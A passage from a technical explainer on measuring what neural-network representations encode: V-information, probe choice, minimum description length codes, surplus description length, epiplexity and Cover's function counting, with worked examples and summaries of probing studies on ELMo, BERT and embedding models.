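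A linear probe could read z₂ directly from the original vector, but after the change of coordinates z₂ is the product of the two entries, and a linear probe gets no information about it. The change made one attribute easier to read and another unreadable to a linear probe, although the mutual information with each stayed at 1 bit.

### Why linear-probe scores rise and fall across layers

In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 experiment, linear probes improved almost up to the last block. In many later experiments, probe accuracy rises and then falls before the final layer. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that in six language models, linear-probe accuracy rose from chance to a peak between 21% and 52% of the way through the network, then dropped by 7 to 12 percentage points towards the end.

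The coin flips can produce such a hump. Suppose one layer outputs (z₁, z₂), the next outputs (z₁, z₁z₂), and a third multiplies the two entries and outputs (z₁, z₂) again. The mutual information with A is 1 bit at every layer, while the linear V-information is 0, then 1, then 0. For softmax probes in general,

I_V(Z→A) = I(A;Z) − smallest average divergence of any probe in V

The mutual information of a whole layer cannot increase with depth, but the divergence can rise or fall. The score therefore rises when the divergence shrinks faster than information is lost, and falls when the divergence grows in later layers, even if the network has lost no information.

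Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, compared how much word information different probes could extract from XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers. They cut recordings in six languages into single words, passed them through the model, and averaged each layer's vectors over time. Each probe was trained to identify which of 76 words a clip contained. The linear probe's estimate of this information peaked in the middle layers. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units extracted more, and a probe made of all the network's remaining layers, retrained for the task, extracted the most. The later layers therefore still held much of the word information that the linear probe missed, but in a nonlinear form.

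The retrained reader has a useful property in theory. Whatever it could do starting from layer 13, it could also do from layer 12, by first computing layer 13. Its V-information can therefore never rise with depth, so a hump cannot appear. At the last layer nothing remains to retrain except a linear probe, and there the estimate of Choi and colleagues fell steeply. (The averaging over time is a complication, since the data-processing inequality covers everything a layer computes and not the average of its vectors.)

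The shape of the curve also depends on the attribute. When Choi and colleagues probed for phonemes (speech sounds) instead of words, the linear curve did not fall in the later layers, and when they dropped rarer words from the word task, the hump shrank. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that in the language model Qwen3-1.7B, probes for whether an answer was correct did best in the middle of the network, while probes that separated refusals from wrong answers improved up to the deepest block. A peak shows where a particular kind of reader best recovers a particular attribute. It is weak evidence about where the network computes that attribute, and no evidence that later layers have discarded it.

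### Estimating V-information from samples

Since nobody knows the true distribution of A and Z, one has to find both V-entropies on a sample of N labelled vectors. Xu and colleagues bound the error this causes. If every log-probability that a model in V assigns lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

|I_V − estimate| ≤ 4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee *PAC*, for "probably approximately correct".

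R_N is the *Rademacher complexity* of the family. To define it, flip a fair coin for each example and write σᵢ = +1 or −1 for the result. Then look for the model in V whose log-probabilities best line up with these random signs:

R_N = E[ sup |(1/N) Σ σᵢ log f[zᵢ](aᵢ)| ]

where sup is the largest value over the family. A family that can match random signs can also fit the accidents of a sample, so its estimates deserve less trust. R_N typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

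If the probes assign every value a probability of at least 1%, B is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.025), the second term alone is then 0.25 nats, more than a third of the 0.69 nats in an attribute with two equally likely values. Reducing this term to 0.01 nats would take over six million examples.

For linear-Gaussian readers with weights of limited size, Xu and colleagues derive a version that depends on the lengths of the vectors and not directly on how many entries they have. Let k_z and k_a be the greatest lengths of the vectors and the attribute, and let M = (k_z + k_a)² + ln 2π. The error is then at most

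(M/(2√N)) × (4 + 4√(2 ln(1/δ)))

The published corollary has 1 in place of the first 4, but the steps of its proof give 4. The bound can be very loose for high-dimensional embeddings because their vectors can be long. A vector with 1,000 entries of about ±1 has a length of about 32. With k_a = 1 and the same sample as before, the bound allows an error of 79 nats on a quantity that cannot exceed 0.5. Scaling the vectors down shrinks the bound, but it also weakens the reader because the weights cannot grow to compensate.

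With 10,000 held-out vectors, one can measure a probe's loss to within about 0.01 bits, but this loss gives only a lower bound on the V-information because it comes from one trained probe. The PAC bound is two-sided, so with enough data it also shows that no other model in V would do much better. Using it requires finding the best model in V on the sample, which is feasible for linear probes because their training problem is convex. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that for large language models, nothing guarantees that training finds the optimum.

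Even then, the guarantee covers only the chosen family. In the exclusive-or example, a large enough sample would correctly show, with high confidence, that linear V-information is close to zero, but a reader that multiplies two numbers would still recover the attribute every time.

Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in methods for "fair" representations, which train an encoder to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a classifier that tries to predict it. On three standard datasets, these methods hid the attribute well from the kind of classifier used in training, but other kinds of neural network recovered more of it, so guarantees against every reader require different methods.

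### Information in a single example

V-information is an average, and it can help to know which examples raise or lower it. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define the *pointwise V-information*, or PVI, of a vector z with label a:

PVI(z→a) = log₂ g′[z](a) − log₂ g[∅](a)

V-information measures how much better the best model in a family V can predict a label with the vector than without it. To estimate it, one trains two models from V, one on the vectors and one on empty inputs. For each held-out example, one takes the log probability that the first model gives the correct label and subtracts the log probability that the second gives it. The average of these differences estimates the V-information.

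For the calibrated probe from earlier, which puts 90% on its answer and is right 90% of the time, a correct answer has a PVI of log₂ 0.9 + 1 = 0.85 bits and a wrong one has log₂ 0.1 + 1 = −2.32 bits. Weighted 90 to 10, these average to the 0.53 bits found before. So PVI can be negative even though V-information can't. A negative value means the probe would have done better on that example by ignoring the input.

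Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the measure to whole language models with text as input. One dataset they used, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or not. "Wash you!", labelled ungrammatical, had a PVI of −4.6 bits for BERT, so the model given the sentence assigned the correct label about one twenty-fifth of the probability that the model without it did. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences had wrong labels, which makes PVI useful for cleaning data.

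Pointwise V-information (PVI) is less stable than values reported to two decimal places suggest. PVIs from different models correlated above 0.8 on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA. PVI also depends on the rest of the dataset, so "That was great!" could have one value among film reviews and another among restaurant reviews. The average PVI over a subgroup, such as long sentences, is not the V-information for that subgroup, because the models g and g′ are the best ones for the whole dataset.

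V-information is more sensitive than accuracy to overfitting. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that after ten rounds of training, V-information estimates were at their lowest for all four models tested, while accuracy had barely dropped. The probability the models assigned to the correct labels had fallen well before they started predicting wrong ones.

### Choosing the reader

The main objection to V-information is that the answer depends on V. The researcher's choice of probe, which mutual information had removed, is back.

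The choice of reader can change which of two representations provides more information about A. Suppose A is the product of two coin flips, z₁ and z₂, each either 1 or −1. One representation is the pair (z₁, z₂), and the other is a single number that equals A 90% of the time and has the wrong sign otherwise. A linear reader can get 0.53 bits about A from the noisy number but none from the pair. If the reader can also multiply, it can get the full bit from the pair, while the noisy number still provides 0.53 bits.

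In real networks, the effect of the choice of probe family V depends on the attribute. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural ones on a language model's internal vectors. On a task with three possible labels, the neural probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate across layers. On another task, related to detecting when the model bypassed its written reasoning, both kinds reached about 80%. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B for two attributes, and the neural probe beat the linear one by 2 to 6 points at every layer from 3 to 8. Reporting results for two or three families takes little extra work and shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice.

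One reply to the objection is to choose V by purpose. If a company will run linear classifiers on its stored embeddings, it needs to know their linear V-information, and information that only a larger network could extract is of no use to it. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) takes this approach to judging images, with V representing a particular kind of imperfect observer. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, go further and call the need to choose V a "crucial design freedom". They measured how well one layer's vectors can reconstruct another's in 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers. For every pair, similarity rose as they allowed more flexible maps, from rotations to rotations with rescaling to any affine map, so whether two layers "contain the same thing"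 depended on which maps were allowed.

Researchers are sometimes interested in two readers of the same material. Frey and Ethayarajh studied more than six million product listings on Etsy and asked how much a listing's text reveals about whether an AI agent would select it. The information usable by a language model rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information people could use.

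Choosing a family of readers to suit a purpose works only if the purpose is clear before the results are in. A researcher who tries several families and reports the one with the most pleasing ranking has learned little about the representations. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) limits the reader by running time instead of by a hand-picked family, which makes the choice less arbitrary, but the results still depend on the time allowed.

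For questions about the network itself, the reader can be modelled on one of the network's own components. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that receives the vectors. A classifier's last layer is usually linear with a softmax, so the right probe for the vectors entering it is linear. The right probe for vectors entering an attention head is another attention head.

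Pimentel and colleagues built a probe for syntax with the same form as an attention head, which multiplies each word's vector by two learned matrices and uses the results to compute a weight for every pair of words. They trained new matrices to predict a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probability of a tree is proportional to the product of the weights on its links. Making the probabilities add up to one requires summing these products over all possible trees. There are far too many trees to add one by one, but the matrix-tree theorem gives the sum directly.

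English sentences carried an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their trees. The attention probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%, from BERT's best layer, and 27.7 bits from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, two related models. These shares of the total may be slightly high, because the 31.2 bits is the score of a large neural probe and the true total could be greater. A more constrained probe, with the two matrices forced to be equal, extracted only 23 bits, so earlier work with probes of that kind had probably underestimated what attention heads can extract. The attention probe extracted much less from an untrained network of the same design.

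The principle narrows the choice of V but does not show what information the network uses. When Pimentel and colleagues replaced the trained weights with those from BERT's own attention heads, no head came close to reproducing the syntax trees. They conclude that the heads could use most of the syntactic information, but leave open whether the heads actually do. Several heads might each use part of it.

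This limit applies to V-information in general, because V-information describes the best reader in the family, not the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems with the same 1 bit of V-information, one of which classifies every case correctly while the other is wrong half the time.

### A text generator as the reader

Most probes answer one question about a vector by choosing from a fixed list of answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, used a language model as the reader so that they could ask almost any question. They gave the model the embedding of an image and a question in words, and it had to write the answer without seeing the image.

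Li and colleagues froze the embeddings from seven public embedding models and, for each model, trained a separate copy of the reader, a small language model called Qwen3-0.6B. A two-layer network converted each embedding into the form of a single token at the start of the reader's prompt. Each copy was trained with the same settings on about 738,000 conversations about images. The test had 900 questions, divided equally between natural images, text in photographs (such as signs), and documents (such as charts and receipts). It included only questions that Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, had answered correctly from the image.

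The test had two modes. The embedding model received only the image in image-only mode, and the image and question together in joint mode. The reader received the question in both modes. The table gives scores in percent, with separate image-only scores for the three types of image.

| Embedding model | Vector length | Image-only, overall | Natural images | Text in photographs | Documents | Joint, overall |
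|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 768 | 28.25 | 58.00 | 13.03 | 13.73 | 4.97 |
| SigLIP | 1,152 | 30.58 | 60.33 | 18.03 | 13.36 | 21.99 |
| Embed-RL-2B | 2,048 | 29.21 | 55.67 | 20.63 | 11.32 | 45.91 |
| VLM2Vec-V2 | 1,536 | 29.26 | 61.00 | 11.60 | 15.19 | 46.09 |
| UME-R1-2B | 1,536 | 31.21 | 62.67 | 16.63 | 14.34 | 51.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 2,048 | 32.92 | 61.67 | 23.67 | 13.42 | 44.87 |
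| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 4,096 | 33.21 | 62.67 | 23.07 | 13.88 | 65.56 |

A model given the images themselves scored 84.30. Given the image-only embedding of one photograph of a basketball game, the reader could describe the scene and where things were, but not the writing or the number on a player's shirt. The reader mostly could not recover exact strings and numbers.

Even the image-only scores overstate what came from the embedding. The reader still scored 20.25 when a vector of zeros replaced the embedding from Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, and 21.13 when another image's embedding replaced it. The correct embedding added about 12 points. More than half of the natural-image questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would explain much of the scores of around 60 in that column. The differences between models are also small. The 95% interval for the best image-only score runs from 30.2 to 36.3,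 and each score comes from a single training run.

Joint mode helped all five models built on vision-language models and roughly doubled the best score. But an embedding model that has seen the question can work out much of the answer before it compresses anything. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the embedding model one question and the reader another. In one trial, the embedding model saw a question about Tumblr, and the reader was asked for Twitter's percentage in a chart. The correct answer was 44, but the reader wrote 10. In all four such trials, the reader's answer followed the question that the embedding model had seen. A joint embedding therefore records the answer to a particular question more than the image in general.

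These scores measure graded answers rather than bits, but like V-information, they depend on the reader. In image-only mode, a reader nearly three times as large scored about 2 points higher on the development questions. Training mattered much more. In earlier trials on a different set of questions, retraining all of the reader's weights gave 57.0, while training only a small add-on gave 38.0. Training on 25,000 conversations instead of the full set gave 30.7, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether more data than the full set would have raised the score further.

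CLIP's joint score of 4.97 is the clearest case of a reader's failure. CLIP cannot encode an image and a question together, so in joint mode the reader received a separate vector for each. The image vector was the same one that gave a score of 28.25 in image-only mode, so a reader that ignored the question vector could have matched that score.

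## Description length: counting the effort of extraction

V-information measures what the best probe in a family can extract, however hard that probe is to find. Two representations can score the same even if a probe needs fifty labelled examples to learn from one and fifty thousand to learn from the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

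### Sending labels to someone who has the vectors

Alice has n vectors with their labels, and Bob has the same vectors without the labels. If both of them hold the same probe p, Alice can send all the labels in

L = −Σ log₂ p(aᵢ|zᵢ)

bits, give or take one bit for the whole message. This is the probe's total log loss. Without a probe she needs n log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels.

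But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe. If the bits he needs to obtain it were not counted, Alice could train a huge network to memorize every label and send an almost empty message. The *codelength* therefore has to include those bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the general problem that a family of models does not determine a code, because a code needs a single distribution. A *universal code* turns the family into one distribution whose codelength is nearly as short as that of the member that fits the data best. Voita and Titov use two universal codes, one that counts the bits for the probe's weights and one that never sends the weights.

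With either code, the expected codelength cannot fall below n × H(A|Z), so mutual information limits how far anyone can compress the labels. A short code also requires a rule from vectors to labels that can be described in few bits or learned from few examples.

### The variational code

The obvious way to send a probe is to send its weights, each rounded to an agreed precision. For a network with a million weights this is very expensive, and most of the digits do not matter. With the *variational code*, Alice pays only for the precision she needs. She and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training then produces a distribution β over weights instead of a single setting, narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for the rest. The codelength is

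L_var = D(β‖α) + E[−Σ log₂ p_θ(aᵢ|zᵢ)]

where E averages over weights θ drawn from β. The divergence D(β‖α), here in bits, is the cost of the model, and the other term is the cost of the labels.

Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, that weight takes 6.6 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it takes 1.2 bits, and a weight left at its prior adds nothing. Alice still has to pick one particular θ from β, and specifying it takes more bits than the formula counts. She can offset the extra by using bits from another message to make the random choice, because Bob can recover those bits once he has the labels and has worked out β.

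Training minimizes the sum of the two code lengths. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours weights near zero, so training also removes hidden units the probe does not need.

### The online code, worked by hand

For the *online code*, Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure. Alice sends a small block of labels without any probe. Both of them train on that block, which gives them identical probes, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the blocks end at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, then

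L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their vectors)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 25%, 50% and 100% of the data.

In this example, the sign task and the word task each have eight yes-or-no labels. The probe counts the labels it has seen for each distinct vector. If it has seen a vector n times, k of them with the label "yes", it gives "yes" a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). In the sign task, the vector alternates between +1, labeled "yes", and −1, labeled "no". In the word task, the vector identifies one of four words, each with its own arbitrary label. The four words appear once each and then again in the same order.

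| Block | Labels | Sign task: probability of correct label | Bits | Word task: probability of correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 2.00 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.17 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 1.66 | 2/3 | 2.34 |
| Total | 8 | | 4.83 | | 6.34 |

After training on all eight labels, the probe classifies every vector correctly in both tasks, so accuracy does not distinguish the two tasks. The word task has a longer code because the labels of the first two words don't help the probe predict the labels of the other two.

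Voita and Titov also split the online codelength into a data part, which is the final probe's loss on all the labels, and a model part, which is the rest. Here the final probe's loss is 2.10 bits in the sign task and 3.32 bits in the word task, so the model parts are 2.73 and 3.02 bits.

### What accuracy hid in ELMo

ELMo is a language model whose layer 0 gives each word the same vector in every sentence, while layers 1 and 2 add context. Voita and Titov probed it for part of speech on 950,028 words of annotated news text, with 45 possible tags. They compared the real tags with a control task, in which each distinct word keeps one random tag wherever it appears. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Encoding the labels without a probe would take about 5,200 kilobits. The table gives accuracy on test data in percent and codelengths in kilobits.

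| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Variational code, real | Variational code, control | Online code, real | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. The vector identifies the word, and the word determines its random tag, whereas the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. But to predict random tags, the probe had to learn a dictionary of arbitrary tags, and accuracy does not measure how much it had to learn. If the text had 40,000 distinct words and each random tag took 4 bits, that dictionary alone would take 160 kilobits. Real tags follow patterns that many words share, so their code is 104 kilobits shorter than the code for random tags, even though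 the probe makes more mistakes on them. The variational training also shrank the probe's two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

At layer 2, accuracy is 8 percentage points higher for the real tags, but the codelengths differ by a factor of six. Codelength also distinguishes layers 1 and 2 on the real task, where their accuracies are so close that changing the random seed can reverse their order.

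Earlier researchers had tried to widen such gaps by shrinking the probe or its training set. Voita and Titov argue that description length makes this tuning unnecessary. They repeated the experiment with ten probes, each with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten settings. The variational code was always shorter for the real tags, at 159 to 163 kilobits compared with 254 to 336 for the random tags. The ordering was therefore stable, though the size of the gap varied with the probe. At layer 2, the online code for the random tags ranged from 696 to 1,016 kilobits.

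In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, a probe on layer 1 reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained weights and 95.7% with the random ones, while the online codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The online codelength for layer 0 was 462 kilobits, so even a random mixture of neighbouring words made the tags much easier to learn. The online and variational codes mostly agreed, with exceptions. On coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), but the online code was shorter (55 against 65).

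### More labels can reverse the ranking

A codelength is a total, so it grows with the number of labels. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, probed a forecasting model for the frequency of sine waves and instead reported the *space saving*, 1 − L/L_uniform, where L_uniform is the codelength without a probe. This helps when datasets differ in size, but the saving still depends on size, because a larger dataset spreads the bits needed to learn the rule over more labels. The saving can also make large differences look small, as when ELMo's layer 0 codelengths of 163 and 267 kilobits become savings of 97% and 95%.

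In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney and colleagues plot a probe's expected loss on new data, L(n), against the number of training examples n. The usual validation loss is the height of this curve at one n, and the online codelength is the area under it up to n. When the curves of two representations cross, either measure can rank them differently depending on n.

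In one example, each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the label says whether a secret subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the string itself, and the other is a single bit that matches the label 90% of the time. With the single bit, encoding each label takes 0.47 bits, however many labels there are. A reader of the strings who knows the form of the rule needs a full bit per label until it has seen 100 linearly independent strings. It can then work out the subset and predict every later label, which takes no further bits. After 50 labels, the codelengths are 23 bits for the single bit and about 50 for the strings, but after 1,000 they are 469 and 100. Anyone who stopped at 50 labels would have found no sign of the label in the strings, although the strings determine it completely.

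Whitney and colleagues propose that the researcher first choose a loss ε that counts as success, and then measure what it costs to get there. The *surplus description length* adds up only the loss above ε:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

The *ε sample complexity* is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε. With ε = 0.2 bits, the single noisy bit never reaches the required loss, so both measures are infinite for it, while the strings have a surplus of about 80 bits. With ε = 0.5 bits, the noisy bit reaches the required loss at once, and the strings' surplus falls to about 50 bits. The ranking now depends on the loss the task requires instead of the number of labels the researcher had.

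The same reversal occurs with real data. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits: a layer from a network trained on photographs, the raw pixels, and eight numbers from an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them). Codelengths and surpluses are in nats, and ε is 0.1.

| Measure | Photograph network | Pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
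| Codelength, 60 labels | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Codelength, 31,936 labels | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Surplus description length | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |
| ε sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

With 60 labels, the autoencoder had the shortest code, but with 31,936 the photograph network did. ELMo's best layer also changed, from layer 0 at 461 labels to layer 1 at 474,838. With the smaller numbers of labels, no representation had come near a loss of 0.1, so the new measures gave only lower bounds, which indicated that it was too early to choose a representation.

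ε must be chosen carefully because both measures are infinite if ε is below the lowest attainable loss. For benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as ε. They also prove a bound on the error in the estimated surplus when losses lie between 0 and 1, but the bound is loose. With 100 separate datasets of about 1,000 examples each and 95% confidence, it allows an error of 230 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1,000. Both measures still depend on the probe and how it is trained.

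Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid choosing ε by subtracting the final model's own test loss:

EDL = L_online − n × (final test loss)

They designed this *excess description length* to study whether fine-tuning draws out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. If every label is an independent coin flip, the excess is about zero on average, because memorizing the training labels does not lower the test loss. Memorizing each word's tag does help with ELMo's control tags, because the same words recur in the test data. The excess is never more than the surplus over the best attainable loss. It also depends on the training procedure, since a higher learning rate may lead to a lower final loss but worse predictions during training.

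### Information relative to beliefs

The online code adds up a reader's losses as it learns. Pimentel and Cotterell instead measure what the vector is worth to their Bayesian reader, or agent, once it has updated its prior belief on a set d of N labelled examples. The *Bayesian mutual information* is

I_θ(Z→A | d) = H_θ(A | d) − H_θ(A | Z, d)

The first term is the agent's average loss on cases drawn from the true distribution when it predicts without the vector, and the second is the same loss when it predicts with the vector. Summing the expected value of this quantity over N = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the number of bits the vectors save in an online code that updates after every label, compared with a code that learns only the label frequencies.

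A false prior can make the quantity negative, as in the earlier example of the two coins, and so can an unlucky sample. If the tally probe is trained on just two pairs of independent flips, +1 with "yes" and −1 with "no", it assigns probability 2/3 to the coincidence continuing. This is the same wrong probability as in the two-coin example, and it produces the same loss of 0.085 bits.

Pimentel and Cotterell found this effect with real embeddings. They trained probes on datasets ranging from one example to a full set of annotated sentences in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. On English dependency labels, the vectors from BERT and its relatives had negative information when there were few examples, while the smaller fastText word vectors did not. They explain that agents with weak priors easily overfit high-dimensional vectors. With more data the BERT-type vectors became useful, and ALBERT's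 gave the most information in English. Random word vectors began far behind fastText on part of speech and slowly approached it, as expected, since both identify only the word. The agents were only approximately Bayesian because they used the single most probable setting of the weights, which amounts to ordinary training with weight decay. An agent that averaged over many settings might have overfitted less.

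With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information converges to a finite value, which is the V-information if the agent's models do not include the true distribution. But codelength keeps growing. Whitney and colleagues describe the surplus over the true conditional entropy as bounded, but Pimentel and Cotterell argue that it is also infinite when the parameters are continuous. The tally probe on the sign task is a simple example. The label is certain, so the entropy is zero and every bit is surplus. If the probe updates after every label, encoding n labels for one sign takes log₂(n + 1) bits in total, which grows without limit. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1 bits, the surplus stops growing after 13 labels for each sign, at about 5 bits for both signs together.

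### Epiplexity: structure without a chosen attribute

All these measures begin with an attribute that a researcher has picked. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi and colleagues apply similar accounting to whole datasets. They consider every program P that can compute the probability of the data X, and draw samples like it, within a time limit T. From these they choose the program P* that minimizes

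|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure an observer with that time limit can find. The other term, evaluated at P*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that remains unpredictable.

Random bits have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as possible. A repeating pattern has little of either. The time limit matters when a cryptographic generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. The string's Shannon entropy is only the length of the seed, but an observer restricted to polynomial time cannot distinguish the string from random bits, so for that observer its time-bounded entropy is nearly its full length and its epiplexity is close to constant.

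Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and keep the combination with the shortest total code for each amount of compute. They estimate the program length in two ways. The faster estimate is the area under the training-loss curve above the final loss, the same subtraction that Voita and Titov used for the model part of the online code. It is a heuristic, because the difference between two upper bounds need not be a bound. The more rigorous estimate comes from an explicit code for a student network that trains on synthetic data from a teacher network. Each step adds to the code length roughly the divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. This estimate takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute. The faster estimate is typically several times larger, but the two usually rank datasets similarly.

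One experiment used cellular automata, rows of on-off cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15 they learned quickly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity negligible. Under rule 54 the loss fell slowly, and epiplexity was high. The three generating programs are almost equally short, so epiplexity does not measure how complicated the source of the data is. It can also fall when the observer has more computing power. In another test with rule 54, epiplexity dropped abruptly beyond a certain compute budget for models that could work through the intermediate steps, probably because they had learned to run the simple rule itself.

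Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games written in two orders. Putting the final board before the moves made the data harder to predict but raised its epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on that order did about as well on chess puzzles as models trained on the other, and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Among natural datasets, web text had the most epiplexity and small images had the least, with over 99% of the information in the images being unpredictable. These results fit the idea that structure learned from one dataset can help with other tasks, but Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on a particular task, since the structure may be irrelevant to it.

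Epiplexity and probing also differ in what counts as a good score. Someone choosing a representation wants the attribute to be easy to learn, while someone choosing training data may want a model to have a lot to learn. Epiplexity also accounts for the time needed to find the model, whereas V-information limits only which models a reader may use.

The closest equivalent to probing is a conditional version, the length of the best time-limited program that predicts the labels from the vectors. This program is short both when one vector entry encodes a verb's tense and when the vectors contain no trace of tense, so a low value does not show that the attribute is easy to read. The time-bounded entropy is near zero in the first case and a full bit per label in the second. Both measures would have the same values for strongly encrypted tense as for vectors with no trace of tense.

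## Baselines and controls for a successful probe

A probe can predict an attribute well even if the network never learned that attribute. With enough weights, it can fit labels unrelated to the vectors, and some of what it memorizes may still hold for the test data. It may also infer the attribute from other information in the vector, such as the word's identity.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

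Take p vectors with d entries each and give every vector a yes-or-no label. There are 2^p ways to do this. A linear probe without an offset can fit a labelling if some hyperplane through the origin has all the "yes" vectors on one side and all the "no" vectors on the other. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the labellings for which such a hyperplane exists. He assumed that the vectors are in *general position*, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The count is

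C(p, d) = 2 Σ (p − 1 choose i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one vector at a time. Take a labelling of the first p vectors that a hyperplane can separate. If one of its separating hyperplanes passes through the new vector, a slight tilt puts that vector on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given vector uses up one dimension, so C(p, d − 1) of the old labellings count twice:

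C(p + 1, d) = C(p, d) + C(p, d − 1)

A single vector has two labellings, and applying the rule repeatedly from there produces the sum.

When p is at most d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and C(p, d) equals 2^p, so a linear probe can fit any labelling. When p is 2d, the sum includes exactly half of the coefficients, so the probe can fit half of all labellings. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes that this fraction falls towards zero as p grows beyond 2d.

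The vectors of the standard BERT model have 768 entries, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of 768 such vectors in general position. It can fit half of all labellings of 1,536 vectors. The share falls sharply around that point, from over 99.9% for 1,400 vectors to less than 0.01% for 1,700.

Including an offset is equivalent to adding an entry that always equals 1. The sum then runs up to d, as in the bound that *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) uses, and the two thresholds become 769 and 1,538. For four points in the plane, the formula gives 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the four outcomes of two coin flips, the other two labellings are exclusive-or and its reverse.

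Real embeddings often violate general position because they occupy only part of the space. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) replace d with the number of dimensions the data span. If 768-entry vectors all lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, and are in general position within it, a probe without an offset can fit half of all labellings of only 100 vectors. But a curved surface can span many more dimensions than its own. A one-dimensional curve that twists through all 768 dimensions gives the probe as much freedom to fit labels as points spread throughout the space.

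### How memorized labels reach the test set

Perfect accuracy on 700 training vectors is no evidence that the vectors encode anything. Test accuracy is better evidence. If each label is set by a separate fair coin flip, any probe's expected accuracy on new labels is 50%, however well it fits the training labels.

Cover's recursion also shows that a good fit to the training vectors may not determine the label of a new vector. Of the C(p, d) labellings that a probe can fit, C(p, d − 1) do not determine the new vector's label, because some separating hyperplanes put it on one side and some on the other. For vectors with 768 entries, the share of such labellings is 96% with 1,536 training vectors and 11% with 7,680.

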